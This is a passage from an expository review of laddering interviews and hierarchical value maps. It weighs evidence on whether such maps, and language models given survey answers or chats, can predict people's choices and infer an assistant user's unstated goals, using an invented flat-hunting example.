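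So the data from Hinkle, who founded the method, show no sign that asking "why?" moves a person upwards. He had only 28 participants, and they were describing themselves, not choosing a product. The result is also better evidence about direction than about how often real chains break, because the model requires links to chain. Still, Hinkle asked about every pair, which makes his study a fairer test of direction than any number of implication matrices from ordinary laddering.

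### What an assistant can infer from two-way links

Prediction doesn't need one-way links. In the flat data, six of the twenty people who wanted to be near the office wanted it for their families, so "near the office" predicts "family" with a probability of 30%. Of the seven people whose ladders ended in family, six had started from "near the office", so "family" predicts "near the office" with a probability of 86%. The backward prediction is much stronger, even though nobody has family life as a means to living near the office.

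*Hierarchical construing*, in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, describes the same ambiguity in that field, where the meaning of "implies" is unsettled. In Hinkle's procedure, the higher construct is the one that others predict, whereas in an earlier scheme from 1958, the more important trait is the one that predicts others. An assistant therefore has to know whether an arrow on a map means "is a good clue to" or "is wanted for the sake of".

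A two-way link between goals doesn't show which one to favour when the user can't have both. Suppose tenants link "more time at home" and "less stress" in both directions, because time at home is relaxing and relaxed people get through their chores faster. If a user says she wants more time at home, the assistant can reasonably guess that she would also like less stress. Now it finds two flats, one on a noisy road ten minutes from work and one on a quiet street 25 minutes away. The quiet street is probably better if she wants the time in order to relax, and the noisy road if she wants to be relaxed so that she has more time for her children. A map that showed only one of the directions would make the assistant too confident about which flat suits her.

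Multiplying along a path also goes wrong in a loop. Suppose half the people who mention less stress stop there and half go on to more time at home, and that the same is true in reverse. An assistant that keeps following the links from "less stress" will go round the loop until it stops, and the chance that it stops at "less stress" is:

1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3

If the AI starts from "more time at home", it has a two-thirds chance of stopping there. So it will most likely infer whichever of the two goals the user mentioned first. The calculation makes that goal look like her priority, although she hasn't told the AI anything about her priorities.

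Van Rekom and Wierenga would still use laddering to find links, but would look for the most central items instead of the highest. They also suspect that interviews drift towards the centre of a person's network because it has the most links, and that further questions then lead away from it. If so, the top of a ladder could partly result from the interviewer not knowing when to stop. For the flat-hunter, this would make "more time at home" a better place to stop than "achievement" or "family", because several routes meet there. An assistant that stopped there would know less about why she wants to move, but would avoid the step at which the multiplication rule went wrong.

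## Whether maps predict choices and behaviour

If a tenant gives "more time at home" as a reason, an assistant still needs to know whether that tenant will rent a different flat from one who wants to save money. Researchers can compare ladders with how much people care about a subject, what they intend to do, what they report having done, or what they later choose. Each comparison is a harder test than the one before, and most researchers have not gone beyond the first two.

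If the links between goals predict nothing that a plain list of goals doesn't, an assistant could skip the chain of "why" questions and offer the user a checklist.

### Weight loss and involvement

Pieters and colleagues tested the links directly in their weight-loss study. They asked the 51 students why they would want to lose weight, without first checking whether they wanted to. The students gave 342 goals, about seven each. Self-esteem came up most often, followed by physical appearance (looking good for oneself), social appearance (being attractive to others) and health.

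The map has four main routes. The first runs from health through good physical condition to a long and happy life. The second is about avoiding the disadvantages of being overweight. The third runs from looking good to being attractive and therefore liked, and the fourth runs from appearance through self-esteem and confidence to achievement and happiness.

When Pieters and colleagues ordered the goals by abstractness, far more links ran upwards than downwards (158 against 34, worked out from their test statistic). This is weaker evidence of a hierarchy than it looks, because they had calculated each goal's abstractness from the same links, and ordering the goals that way tends to make most links point up.

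The students also rated losing weight on four seven-point scales, such as unimportant to important. The average of the four was their involvement. Pieters and colleagues then used regression to see how much of the difference in involvement between students they could explain from the goals each student mentioned, from the links, or from both:

| Predictors | Number used | Variation in involvement explained |
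|---|---|---|
| Goals | 5 | 27% |
| Links | 4 | 38% |
| Goals and links | 9 | 43% |

Adding the links to the goals improved the prediction significantly, but the reverse did not. So when a student mentions both appearance and self-esteem, whether she connects them seems to predict how much she cares better than the two goals do.

However, the comparison favoured the links, because the computer that picked the predictors had as many as 49 links to choose from but only twelve goals. It kept adding whichever predictor helped most until the next one made no significant difference. With so few students, some links will fit by luck. A rough calculation suggests that the best four of 49 would explain 35% to 40% of the variation even if none had anything to do with involvement. If the computer chose only from the 17 links common enough to appear on the map, the figure would be about a quarter. The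 observed 38% could therefore be a real effect or mostly luck. Pieters and colleagues, who called the study exploratory, didn't test the same four links on a second group of students, which would have settled the question.

Even if there is a real effect, the number of links may partly measure how much effort students put into the form. A link requires two filled boxes in a row, and a student with no wish to lose weight could leave boxes blank.

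Even if the result holds up, it would only help an assistant judge how much a user cares about moving, not choose a flat for her.

### Attitudes and intentions

People may connect a goal to their other goals because they already care about it, rather than care about it because of those connections. An experiment can separate these explanations. *Antecedents of Educational Goal Commitment* (2012) reports one on the transition from school to college, with 702 high-school students. The researchers manipulated how abstract the goal was and how well it was integrated (roughly, how closely it was tied to other goals). Both affected the students' commitment by changing how important the goal seemed to them. This is better evidence that a goal's place in a hierarchy matters than any correlation from a questionnaire, though students who are committed to college may not enrol.

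Bagozzi, Bergami and Leone (2003), in *Hierarchical representation of motives in goal-setting*, studied something closer to a real decision. They asked 151 officers and 435 enlisted soldiers why they had volunteered for the Italian Army, then used these motives and the links between them to explain the soldiers' attitudes, commitment and intention to re-enlist. Re-enlisting resembles renting a flat more than choosing a drink does, because people live with the result for years. But soldiers who have just written down their reasons for joining may state an intention that fits those reasons, even if they act differently when their term ends.

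Goals led to intentions less directly in Bagozzi and Dabholkar's recycling study, because attitudes and past behaviour came in between. The fifteen salient goals ranged from reducing waste and keeping rubbish out of landfills up to good health and providing for future generations. Two people who care equally about future generations might still differ in their intention to recycle if only one of them has been sorting her rubbish for years. An assistant might likewise learn more from a flat-hunter's last three addresses than from her values.

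Values can still help explain behaviour. *Why do consumers recycle?* (2017) compared three theories of recycling and found that value-belief-norm theory explained it best. In that theory, values affect behaviour by changing what people believe about the consequences and what they feel obliged to do. One of the other two was the theory of planned behaviour, which relies on attitudes, social pressure and people's sense of control.

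### How much a value could predict

Each step between a value and an action weakens the prediction. Suppose that a value correlates 0.5 with an attitude, the attitude 0.5 with an intention, and the intention 0.5 with what people do. If the value works only through these steps, its correlation with behaviour is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Suppose that half of all tenants hold the value and half rent near their office. Someone who knew every tenant's value would correctly guess whether they rent near their office about 56% of the time, against 50% by tossing a coin. A map that uses only its top level can't beat that accuracy, even if it identifies every tenant's value correctly. The lower levels should do better because fewer steps separate them from the choice. Wanting a short commute, for example, rules out many more flats than valuing family does.

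The figures of 0.5 are invented, but a study of patients with high blood pressure found effects of about this size. In *The Bases of Goal Setting in the Self-regulation of Hypertension*, Taylor, Bagozzi and colleagues (2006) had 219 patients at a university clinic fill in a hard-laddering form, starting from up to five reasons for lowering or maintaining their blood pressure. The researchers sorted the answers into thirteen goals, such as preventing disease, living longer and meeting family obligations. The patients also completed six other measures, including their intention to control their blood pressure and how hard they had tried over the past four weeks.

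Taylor and colleagues then compared the patients who mentioned each goal or link with those who didn't. Only two of the differences for goals were significant, both involving family obligations, compared with eighteen for links. For example, patients who linked good health to an active life reported trying harder.

This may be weaker support for asking about links than it looks. Thirteen goals and six measures allow 78 comparisons, of which about four should come out significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the two significant results for goals are no better than chance. Whether the eighteen for links are better than chance depends on how many links Taylor and colleagues tested, which they don't report. If they tested only the 22 links on the women's map, chance would produce about seven significant results, so eighteen would be impressive. If they tested all 89 links that women mentioned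 at least once, chance would produce about 27.

The individual effects are also small. Three links correlated with how hard patients had tried, at roughly 0.14 to 0.17, so each explains 2% or 3% of the differences in effort between patients. In the largest effect overall, patients who said that preventing disease would help them meet family obligations felt more strongly that people important to them wanted them to control their blood pressure. That makes sense, but at most fourteen patients made this link.

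The patients reported their own efforts over the four weeks before the survey. A better test would have used their blood pressure at the next appointment.

Values may also predict some people's choices better than others'. In a survey for *A functional approach to instrumental and terminal values*, people who favoured instrumental values over terminal ones tended to focus on what a product does and judge it piece by piece. Those who favoured terminal values cared more about what the product symbolises and judged it by their feelings. This fits poorly with the means-end model, because the people most attached to the values at the top of a map may be the least likely to decide by working up from the attributes. Such a person might choose a flat by how it feels when they walk in, and only later give its closeness to the office as a reason.

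### What employees say they work on

Researchers can also start from something a person has already done. *Sensemaking from Actions* (van Rekom, van Riel and Wierenga, 2000) reports more of the study at the Dutch software house, where staff had accepted many links in both directions. Interviewers asked employees what they had been doing at a particular time, such as ten o'clock the previous morning, and then why. The researchers reasoned that a booking clerk can easily praise customer-friendliness, but spending an hour finding someone a seat on a full flight is better evidence of it.

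They first checked the stability of the interview results by randomly splitting the 25 interviews into two groups. Agreement between the groups on which goals came up often enough to count was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the links between goals was only 0.55, or 0.43 with a higher cut-off. So different employees from the same company named much the same goals but linked them differently. The later survey about the links between 24 of these goals gave much more stable results. The share of people accepting each link correlated 0.90 between two halves of the respondents.

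Nine months after that survey, van Rekom and colleagues sent out another. This time 143 employees rated 23 of the goals on how important they were, how self-evident a part of the job they were, and how intensively the employee was working on them. The table shows how well the average ratings correlated with each goal's position on the two maps:

| Position of the goal | Importance | Self-evidence | Intensity of work |
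|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links, survey | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Height on the map, survey | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Number of links, interviews | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Height on the map, interviews | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

The survey did very well and the interviews very badly. As with the students choosing an employer, the number of links mattered more than height. With only 23 goals, the interviews' correlation of 0.07 is compatible with a true value from about −0.35 to 0.47, so they might have some predictive power. But they clearly did worse than the survey, and most hierarchical value maps are made from interviews.

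One goal shows what can go wrong. In the interviews, "bring in orders" tied with "deliver quality" for the most links of the 24 goals. On seeing the interview maps, the managers decided that their staff were too preoccupied with orders, and changed the reward structure to put more weight on profit and client satisfaction. Yet in the survey of links, "bring in orders" came only tenth, and in the final survey it had the fourth-lowest rating for how intensively people worked on it. The managers may have corrected a problem they didn't have. (If the new rewards came in before the final survey, they could also have lowered the rating.)

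Even the correlation of 0.80 doesn't show that a map predicts what a person does, because it compares goals rather than people. It means that the goals staff connect to the most other goals are, on average, the ones they say they work on hardest. These averages can't show whether an employee who links professionalism to satisfied clients spends her day differently from one who doesn't, which an assistant would need to know.

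A more mundane reason for the high correlation is that some goals sound good. Hardly anyone will deny that being professional leads to quality, or admit to not working on it, and nobody observed what the employees did. The average ratings for importance and intensity of work correlated 0.91, so the question about work may have measured much the same approval as the question about importance.

### Choices made later

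None of these studies followed people until they made a choice. Some couldn't have tested prediction, because everyone in them had already made the same choice. For example, Winterstein, Zhu and Habisch (2023), in *How personal and social-focused values shape the purchase intention for organic food*, interviewed 31 people in Germany and 30 in Thailand, all recruited as buyers of organic food. Their ladders may well explain how organic shoppers think, but without interviews with people who don't buy organic food, we can't tell whether the same values are just as common among them. Responsibility for one's family, which mattered a great deal to the Thai shoppers, might be equally important to Thais who don't buy organic food.

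In a proper test, researchers would interview tenants while they are still looking, predict what each one will rent, and then compare the predictions with what they actually rent. They would also need another method to compare against, and conjoint analysis is an obvious one. In conjoint analysis, people choose between invented options whose attributes vary, and a statistical model estimates how much weight each person gives to each attribute. A flat-hunter might choose between several pairs of flats, such as a small one near the office and a large one further out. The model can then predict her next choice without any information about her reasons.

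Morris and colleagues estimated people's weights for homes in much this way. The estimates closely matched the weights people reported, which supports asking about attributes. To justify including consequences, values and links as well, a researcher would have to show that adding them to the attribute weights improves predictions for choices the model hasn't seen. The comparison should include a plain list of each tenant's goals, because otherwise any improvement could come from the goals alone.

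Timing would also affect the result. If researchers ladder tenants the day before they sign a lease, many will already have a flat in mind and give reasons that fit it. The ladder would then predict the choice very accurately, even though the reasons in it had not influenced that choice.

### Predicting a choice and knowing the reason

A system can predict someone's choice without identifying the reason for it. For example, a program that predicted "buys organic" for all 61 organic shoppers would be right every time, even though the reasons differed between the German and Thai samples. The Germans stressed the health of the environment and social responsibility, neither of which emerged as a value in Thailand. The samples were also recruited differently. The German shoppers came from organic shops and farmers' markets, and the Thai shoppers came from the researchers' own circles and their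 contacts.

The same is true of flats. Suppose the twenty invented flat-hunters who want to be near the office can choose between two identical flats, one ten minutes from work and the other an hour away. All twenty will presumably take the nearer one. A program with no information about their goals could predict all twenty choices, but its best guess at their reasons would be right for only six.

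Other choices do separate the reasons. Here are the four reasons that a user might have had for asking for a flat near the office, with what each would lead her to choose if it were all she cared about:

| Choice | Family time | Study | Exercise | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes' walk from work, or an hour by train at the same rent | Ten minutes | Ten minutes | Ten minutes | Ten minutes |
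| Ten minutes' walk, or half an hour's walk at the same rent | Ten minutes | Ten minutes | Half an hour | Either |
| Ten minutes' walk, or a bus ride away and much cheaper even with fares | Ten minutes | Ten minutes | Ten minutes | Bus ride |
| Next to a nursery, or on a quieter street, both ten minutes away | Nursery | Quieter street | Either | Either |

An assistant could score highly on choices like the first without helping someone who wants exercise or lower costs. A test of ordinary listings might contain many such choices, because one flat is often better for nearly everyone. The other three rows are a better test of whether the assistant has understood the request.

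Knowing the reason doesn't guarantee a correct prediction either. A mother who wants more time with her children may turn down the flat next to the nursery because the kitchen is damp, or because her partner hates it. An assistant could be right about her goal and still predict her choice less accurately than a conjoint model that estimates how much she cares about kitchens.

An assistant needs only to predict a user's choices to sort a list of flats much like the ones she has already seen, and her past choices may be the best guide. It needs to know the reasons behind those choices when her circumstances change or when the best option is something she didn't ask for. Suppose her employer lets her work from home four days a week. Her past choices would still show a strong preference for flats near the office. If she wanted to save on fares, she now has much less reason to pay for a central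 flat. If she wanted to walk to work for the exercise, she might want to live near a park instead.

The assistant doesn't have to get the reason exactly right, though. Confusing family time with study does no harm in the second and third rows of the table, where both lead to the same flat, but it does in the last row. So a fair test of a map would use choices where the likely reasons lead to different picks, and count how often the assistant's pick is better than the one it would have made by taking the request literally. A map could do well on this test even if the assistant often inferred the wrong value from it.

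An assistant can still pass such a test with a wrong guess about the reason. Someone may take the flat half an hour's walk away because she likes the street, not because she wants the exercise. An assistant that assumes she wants the exercise would predict this choice correctly, but might then find her a cheaper flat with a longer walk on an uglier street. Observing more of her choices, or asking her what she liked about the first flat, would help to separate the two reasons.

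## How well one person's values can be inferred from others they state

An assistant usually has no record of a user's choices when she makes a request. It has only her words and information about other people. It can base a first guess about her unstated goals on the goals of people who made the same request, or on other values she has mentioned.

### From thirty people to one

For the invented flat-hunters who wanted to be near the office, an assistant's best guess, "family", is right only 30% of the time. Picking one of the four values at random would be right 25% of the time, so using the thirty interviews improves the assistant's accuracy by five percentage points.

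An AI would do worse if it looked at the whole map and chose the value at the end of the thickest line. That value is achievement, the most common on the map, but only thirteen of the thirty people gave it, and it applies to only four of the twenty who wanted to be near the office.

Some requests give away much more than others. Normalised entropy measures this. It is 0 if everyone who makes a request has the same goal and 1 if their goals are spread evenly:

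entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …) ÷ log₂ k

The *p*s are the shares of people with each goal, and *k* is the number of possible goals. With four possible values, "near the office" scores 0.99. "Home office" scores 0.23 because nine of the ten people who wanted one wanted it for achievement. The map is therefore nearly useless for guessing the values of people who wanted to be near the office, but rather good for those who wanted a home office.

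A map can also combine people's reasons in a way that describes none of them. With a cut-off of 5, the map for flats has seven links, but nobody's ladder has more than three. A company can use the map to write one advertisement that mentions family, health and achievement and reaches three groups of tenants. But an assistant that treated the map as a profile of its user would look for a flat with a nursery next door, a quiet room for a desk and a pleasant half-hour walk to work, although nobody in the sample gave reasons for wanting all three.

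Kilwinger and van Dam point out, however, that one interview covers only part of a person's network of reasons, which is why researchers pool interviews. The share of people who care about family could therefore be much higher than the 30% who mentioned it, since some of the people whose ladders ended in health presumably have children too.

### Neighbours on Schwartz's circle

Values can also be inferred from Schwartz's circle, on which neighbouring values go together and opposite ones conflict. Achievement sits between power (status, and control over people or money) and hedonism (pleasure). Benevolence and universalism (concern for people in general and for nature) are roughly opposite it. Going by the circle, a user who says she wants to get ahead at work is a little more likely to care about status and a little less likely to put helping others first.

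How much more likely depends on the correlation between the two values. If people's ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that someone above the median on one value is also above the median on the other is:

1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Someone who scores above the median on one value would have a 60% chance of scoring above the median on another if the two had a correlation of 0.3, compared with 50% if they were uncorrelated and 40% if the correlation were −0.3. Even with a correlation of 0.3, an assistant that inferred a neighbouring value in Schwartz's circle from a stated one would be wrong 40% of the time. The circle could therefore be a nearly universal pattern and still be a weak guide to any one user's values.

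Values that are neighbours on the circle tend to rank high in the same people, but one doesn't necessarily serve the other, as it does in a means-end link. Means-end links can even connect values on opposite sides of the circle. Suppose a mother takes an evening course to get a better job so that she can provide for her children. Her ladder goes from achievement to family. An assistant that relied on the circle would take her ambition as a sign that she cares less about looking after others, even though she is ambitious because she wants to look after her children.

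*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) sets up a test of whether people's general values predict the values they apply in particular situations. Participants choose and rank the values behind their answers to concrete situations, and a language model assigns each value to one of Schwartz's ten types. The researchers then check whether a person's general values questionnaire puts those types in the same order. They make the same comparison with other participants' questionnaires, grouped by how similar they are to the person's own. This second comparison is a sensible baseline for flat-hunting too, because if a stranger's questionnaire predicts the order of a tenant's priorities as well as her own does, she doesn't need to fill one in.

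### Predicting survey answers from other answers

The most direct tests give a language model some of a person's stated values and ask it to predict the rest. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, used the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, politics, trust, work and much else. They turned the answers of about 93,000 people into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, a model read up to 200 statements and then had to choose the person's position on 39 other questions. In the simpler version of the test, which merged similar answers into broad positions, the results were:

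| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographic facts only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% |
| Commonest answer in the whole survey | 65.0% |
| Commonest answer among the most similar of 1,600 people | 70.4% |
| Commonest answer among the most similar people in the whole survey | 73.7% |
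| A small model trained on the survey | 74.7% |

After reading 200 of a person's statements, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, was slightly worse at predicting their other answers than a program that always gave the most popular answer. The gap was wider with the full range of answers (35.6% against 48.7%), and GPT-4o did better with demographic facts alone (40.7%) than with the 200 statements.

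The popular-answer program had an advantage because it had data on how thousands of real people had answered, which GPT-4o lacked. But a map would give an assistant much the same advantage, so the result counts against the strongest form of the no-map view, which holds that a model has already learned what people tend to want. The two methods that did best both used records of individual people, which is another reason to keep whole ladders and not only totals.

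But thirty ladders are far too few for this kind of matching. Copying the answer of the most similar person among 1,600 was right only 65.7% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. The improvement came from taking a vote among several similar people, and a sample of thirty tenants may not contain enough of them.

How much one value reveals about another also depends on the subject. With 200 statements, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37% to 73% on religious values and from 54% to 72% on trust, but it stayed at 58% on economic values and fell from 80% to 79% on happiness. Part of the success with religion may come from questions that nearly repeat one another, since someone's belief in God presumably reveals much of what she thinks about life after death. A flat-hunter's wish for a short commute overlaps much less with her wish to see her children.

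Accuracy varied between populations too. A small version of Llama, an openly available model, was best at predicting people in Oceania and worst in South America. Training it on the survey raised its accuracy by 18 points in South America and by 12.5 in Oceania. The Oceanian respondents were all from New Zealand and gave more uniform answers, which are easier to predict with any method. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four models predicted the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from their answers on topics such as health, work and freedom, but again "not equally everywhere".

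### Digital twins

Since 2024, researchers have given models much more information about each person. A digital twin is a language model that is given one person's earlier answers and used to predict how that person would answer new questions. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking and economic preferences. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to apply for a particular job.

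Peng and colleagues scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. For example, on a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
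|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Once the model had the demographic facts, adding the 500 answers made no significant difference to accuracy but did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how both can happen with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. If the model knows only their demographics, it may answer 3 for both. With the full data it may answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts them in the right order. Even so, the correlation is only 0.2, which by the formula for neighbouring values means a 56% chance of putting two random people in the right order.

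Replacing the underlying model, GPT-4.1, with newer ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro didn't help. The highest correlation in any version was 0.23. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own answers.

Two of the twins' weaknesses matter for inferring unstated goals. They did worse on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and tended to give that answer. An assistant with the same tendency would too readily infer that a user values family life and would overlook a wish to impress the boss. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose politics or religious habits were not moderate. An assistant with this weakness would guess wrong more often for these users, and an overall accuracy figure would not show this.

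In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got much better results from an existing German household survey. They gave three small, openly available models up to 728 answers from each of 500 people and had them predict the same person's answers to 183 other questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.59, which is enough to put two random people in the right order about 70% of the time. One model scored 65% to 66% with no information about the person and 76.2% with all of it. The gain was largest on questions where the model had done badly without personal information, often because the person's answer wasn't the most common one, and these are the cases where an assistant needs the most help.

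Only about seven of the 183 questions were about attitudes, values or personality, so the results don't show that values have become easy to infer. Far more were about migration, housing and household equipment, work or income, and such facts often follow from one another. Kinzinger and Hartmann also split one survey at random, so a test question could be closely related to questions whose answers the model had read, whereas Peng and colleagues ran entirely new studies. This may explain much of the difference between their results.

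The amount of data is also a problem. Kinzinger and Hartmann first added the 182 questions on which people differed most (those with the highest entropy), and on average this didn't improve accuracy over demographic facts alone. Most of the gain came from the next 364. They got similar results when they chose the questions at random, so the number of questions seems to have mattered more than which ones they chose. A flat-hunter who has made one request and a couple of passing remarks has provided far less data than 546 answers.

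Without such data, a model may rely on assumptions about a person's country. These might help predict how Danes and Portuguese differ on average, but not how one Dane differs from another. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated respondents with real ones in the European Social Survey. Among people in the same country, the average correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.027. A simple statistical formula using age, gender, education, income and political leaning typically reached 0.21, though it had the advantage of being fitted to the real answers. On social values, the simulated answers correlated slightly negatively with the real ones.

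### What a conversation reveals

Over time, people may tell an assistant a lot about their lives, though they don't answer hundreds of survey questions. In *AI and My Values* (2026), twenty people in their twenties chatted with a chatbot about their daily lives for one to seven weeks, sending about 160 messages each on average. A model then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire. The participants saw two charts of their values, one from their own answers and one from the model's predictions, without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the chart from their own answers and five preferred the model's.

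If people had no real preference, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The five who preferred the model's chart had sent about as many messages as the rest (154 against 161), so there is no sign that longer conversations produced better charts, though twenty people are too few to rule it out. The result is fairly encouraging about what an assistant can learn from remembered conversations, since a quarter of people preferred a chart based on a month of casual talk to their own self-description. But it is discouraging about relying on that memory, because most people would have been better served by a questionnaire.

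Interviews on the right subject may work better than casual talk for inferring someone's values. Zhang, Liang and colleagues, in *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, gave three models transcripts of 15- to 25-minute interviews with 19 staff of after-school programmes. The models had to predict how strongly each person would agree with fifteen reasons for exercising, such as enjoyment, guilt or pressure from others. The interviews helped more than demographic facts did, and their relevance mattered more than their length.

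The models captured the general pattern but made people seem too similar. They also failed to reproduce the questionnaire's structure, meaning how the different motives go together. This would be serious for a value map, because a model can predict fairly well that someone exercises for fun and feels guilty when she doesn't, and still be wrong about how the two motives are connected.

An assistant could keep what it learns about a user as a short written description instead of storing old messages. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a model summarise the values behind a person's earlier judgements, and predicted further judgements from the summary. The summaries kept more than 70% of the useful information and were more informative than demographics. Their great advantage is that users can read and correct them.

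But summaries lose detail. When Kinzinger and Hartmann replaced people's original answers with a summary, accuracy fell by six or seven points for two of their three models. One woman had said that "I react annoyed when interrupted" didn't apply to her at all, the lowest of six options. The summary recorded only that she doesn't get annoyed, which would fit a milder answer just as well.

### Goals people don't think to mention

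All these tests assume the person's own answers are correct. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, found that people's lists of what they want are badly incomplete. They asked business students to write down every objective that mattered in choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. The students then saw a master list of about thirty objectives, ticked the relevant ones and marked which of these they had already written down.

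| Decision | People | Relevant objectives ticked | Already written down | Only recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time students choosing an MBA | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executives choosing an MBA | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Students choosing an internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

People left out more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The internship students were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through. They rated the objectives they had only recognised almost as important as those they had written down, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a scale from 1 to 9. Among the executives, who ranked their objectives a week later, 35% had not written down the one they ranked first.

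Although ticking a box takes no effort, the students probably didn't tick objectives carelessly. They left about half of the master list unticked, and when Bond and colleagues added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, its average rating was only 2.9. Bond and colleagues also argue that the students weren't ticking objectives to look thorough, because the answers were anonymous and nobody would rate an objective highly if they had ticked it only for appearances. None of this shows that the recognised objectives would have changed anyone's decision, and Bond and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on this.

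In a real case, Keeney interviewed twelve executives about the aims of a new software company. On average, each mentioned only 36% of the 39 objectives in the combined list. This figure is weaker evidence about personal goals, because these were the company's aims and an executive may have left some for colleagues to mention.

If people in laddering interviews forget as much, a map will understate how common many goals are. Suppose ten of thirty tenants want a flat near the office partly for their health, and each has an even chance of mentioning it. There is a 38% chance that fewer than five will mention it, in which case a map with a cut-off of 5 would omit a goal that a third of the sample holds.

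### A map as a list of prompts

Bond and colleagues' results suggest using a map to remind the user of goals she might have, so that she can say which are hers. Any single guess about a flat-hunter's value is usually wrong, but a list of all four values includes the right one for everybody. When the map is used this way, its counts no longer have to be accurate and its links don't have to form chains.

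A checklist for prompting users should keep the rare reasons that a map's cut-off removes, since a user is most likely to think of the common ones herself. Even the links that only one farmer made in the banana study could be useful on the list, because they may remind another farmer of a reason he had forgotten.

How the list is organised also matters. In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) asked students why they had missed so many objectives when choosing a poster. About half said they had thought too narrowly, and about a third said they hadn't thought hard enough. The earlier data fitted the first explanation, since people had listed many objectives of one kind and hardly any of another.

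Bond and colleagues then tried two remedies on 158 business students. Students given a blank page listed an average of 9.2 objectives for choosing an MBA, while those given a page with headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits" listed 12.7. A third group saw four sample objectives and listed about 10.5 after an adjustment for those four, which was not significantly more than the blank-page group. Three of the four samples were about the reputation or ranking of the school or its teachers, so they may have kept students thinking about prestige.

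This is a reason to show a flat-hunter broad headings from the upper part of a map, such as family, health, money and work, rather than a few specific suggestions like "near a nursery". An assistant that offers only its best guesses could narrow her thinking. But headings alone won't be enough, because even with help, the students in the follow-up missed many objectives that they recognised once they saw the full list.

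None of this requires a hierarchical value map. Bond and colleagues made their master lists by brainstorming and talking to students, and for the internships they also used the participants' own answers. A language model could write a similar list in seconds. Interviews would still add reasons that neither the researchers nor the model had thought of, and the map's links could help sort a long list under headings.

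People also recognise many objectives when they see a list, so their answers don't show the assistant which ones matter most. The students ticked about fourteen each. A flat-hunter who ticks family, health, money and study has told the assistant little about which flat to choose. The assistant would learn more by asking her to rank them, or to choose between two flats that serve different objectives.

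## Language models that interview people and build maps

Thirty ladders are too few for much of what an assistant would use them for. In the flat example, ten people wanted to be near the office to have more time at home, and six of them wanted that time for their families. With only ten people, that 60% has a margin of error of about thirty percentage points. If 3,000 tenants gave ladders in the same proportions, the figure would come from a thousand people and the margin would be about three points. A designer could then keep whole ladders, look only at those from tenants who resemble the user, and still have enough to count.

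Human interviewers rarely reach such numbers. *Designing AI-Based Systems for Qualitative Data Collection and Analysis* (Rietz, 2021) reviewed laddering studies in information systems and found that the recent ones averaged 45 participants and about 26 hours of interviewing. Software can hold many conversations at once, and language models can also code the answers. They can even draw a map without interviewing anybody, which costs less still, but such a map is much harder to trust.

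### Chatbots that ask why

Rietz's own laddering chatbot, Ladderbot, doesn't use a language model. It asks for three things a person uses, such as functions of a smartphone, and ladders each in turn, drawing on 29 prewritten questions and prompts. After the opening "why", it has a 75% chance of asking a second plain "why" and then a 25% chance of asking a third. It then moves on to techniques that Rietz adapted from Reynolds and Gutman, using each at most once per ladder. It might ask the person to imagine that the function didn't exist, or ask whether she would have answered differently a few years ago. It can respond to a bare "no", but it has no knowledge of the subject.

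Rietz compared Ladderbot with two online forms, one of which, like Ladderbot, showed the person's answers as a growing tree. Over one week, 256 people in Germany, mostly students, explained why they used their smartphones. The table combines the two forms, which gave similar results, and divides Rietz's totals by the number of people.

| Average per person | Ladderbot (85 people) | Forms (171 people) |
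|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Answers | 29.2 | 13.2 |
| Words | 230 | 80 |
| Links leading to consequences | 22.6 | 9.1 |
| Links leading to values | 8.7 | 8.3 |

KIT's *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022), which announces Rietz and Maedche's journal article, highlights the first half of this result, that people gave Ladderbot twice as many answers and wrote about 30% more in each. But the extra answers were mostly about consequences, so an assistant looking for the goal behind a request would have gained little from the additional nine minutes.

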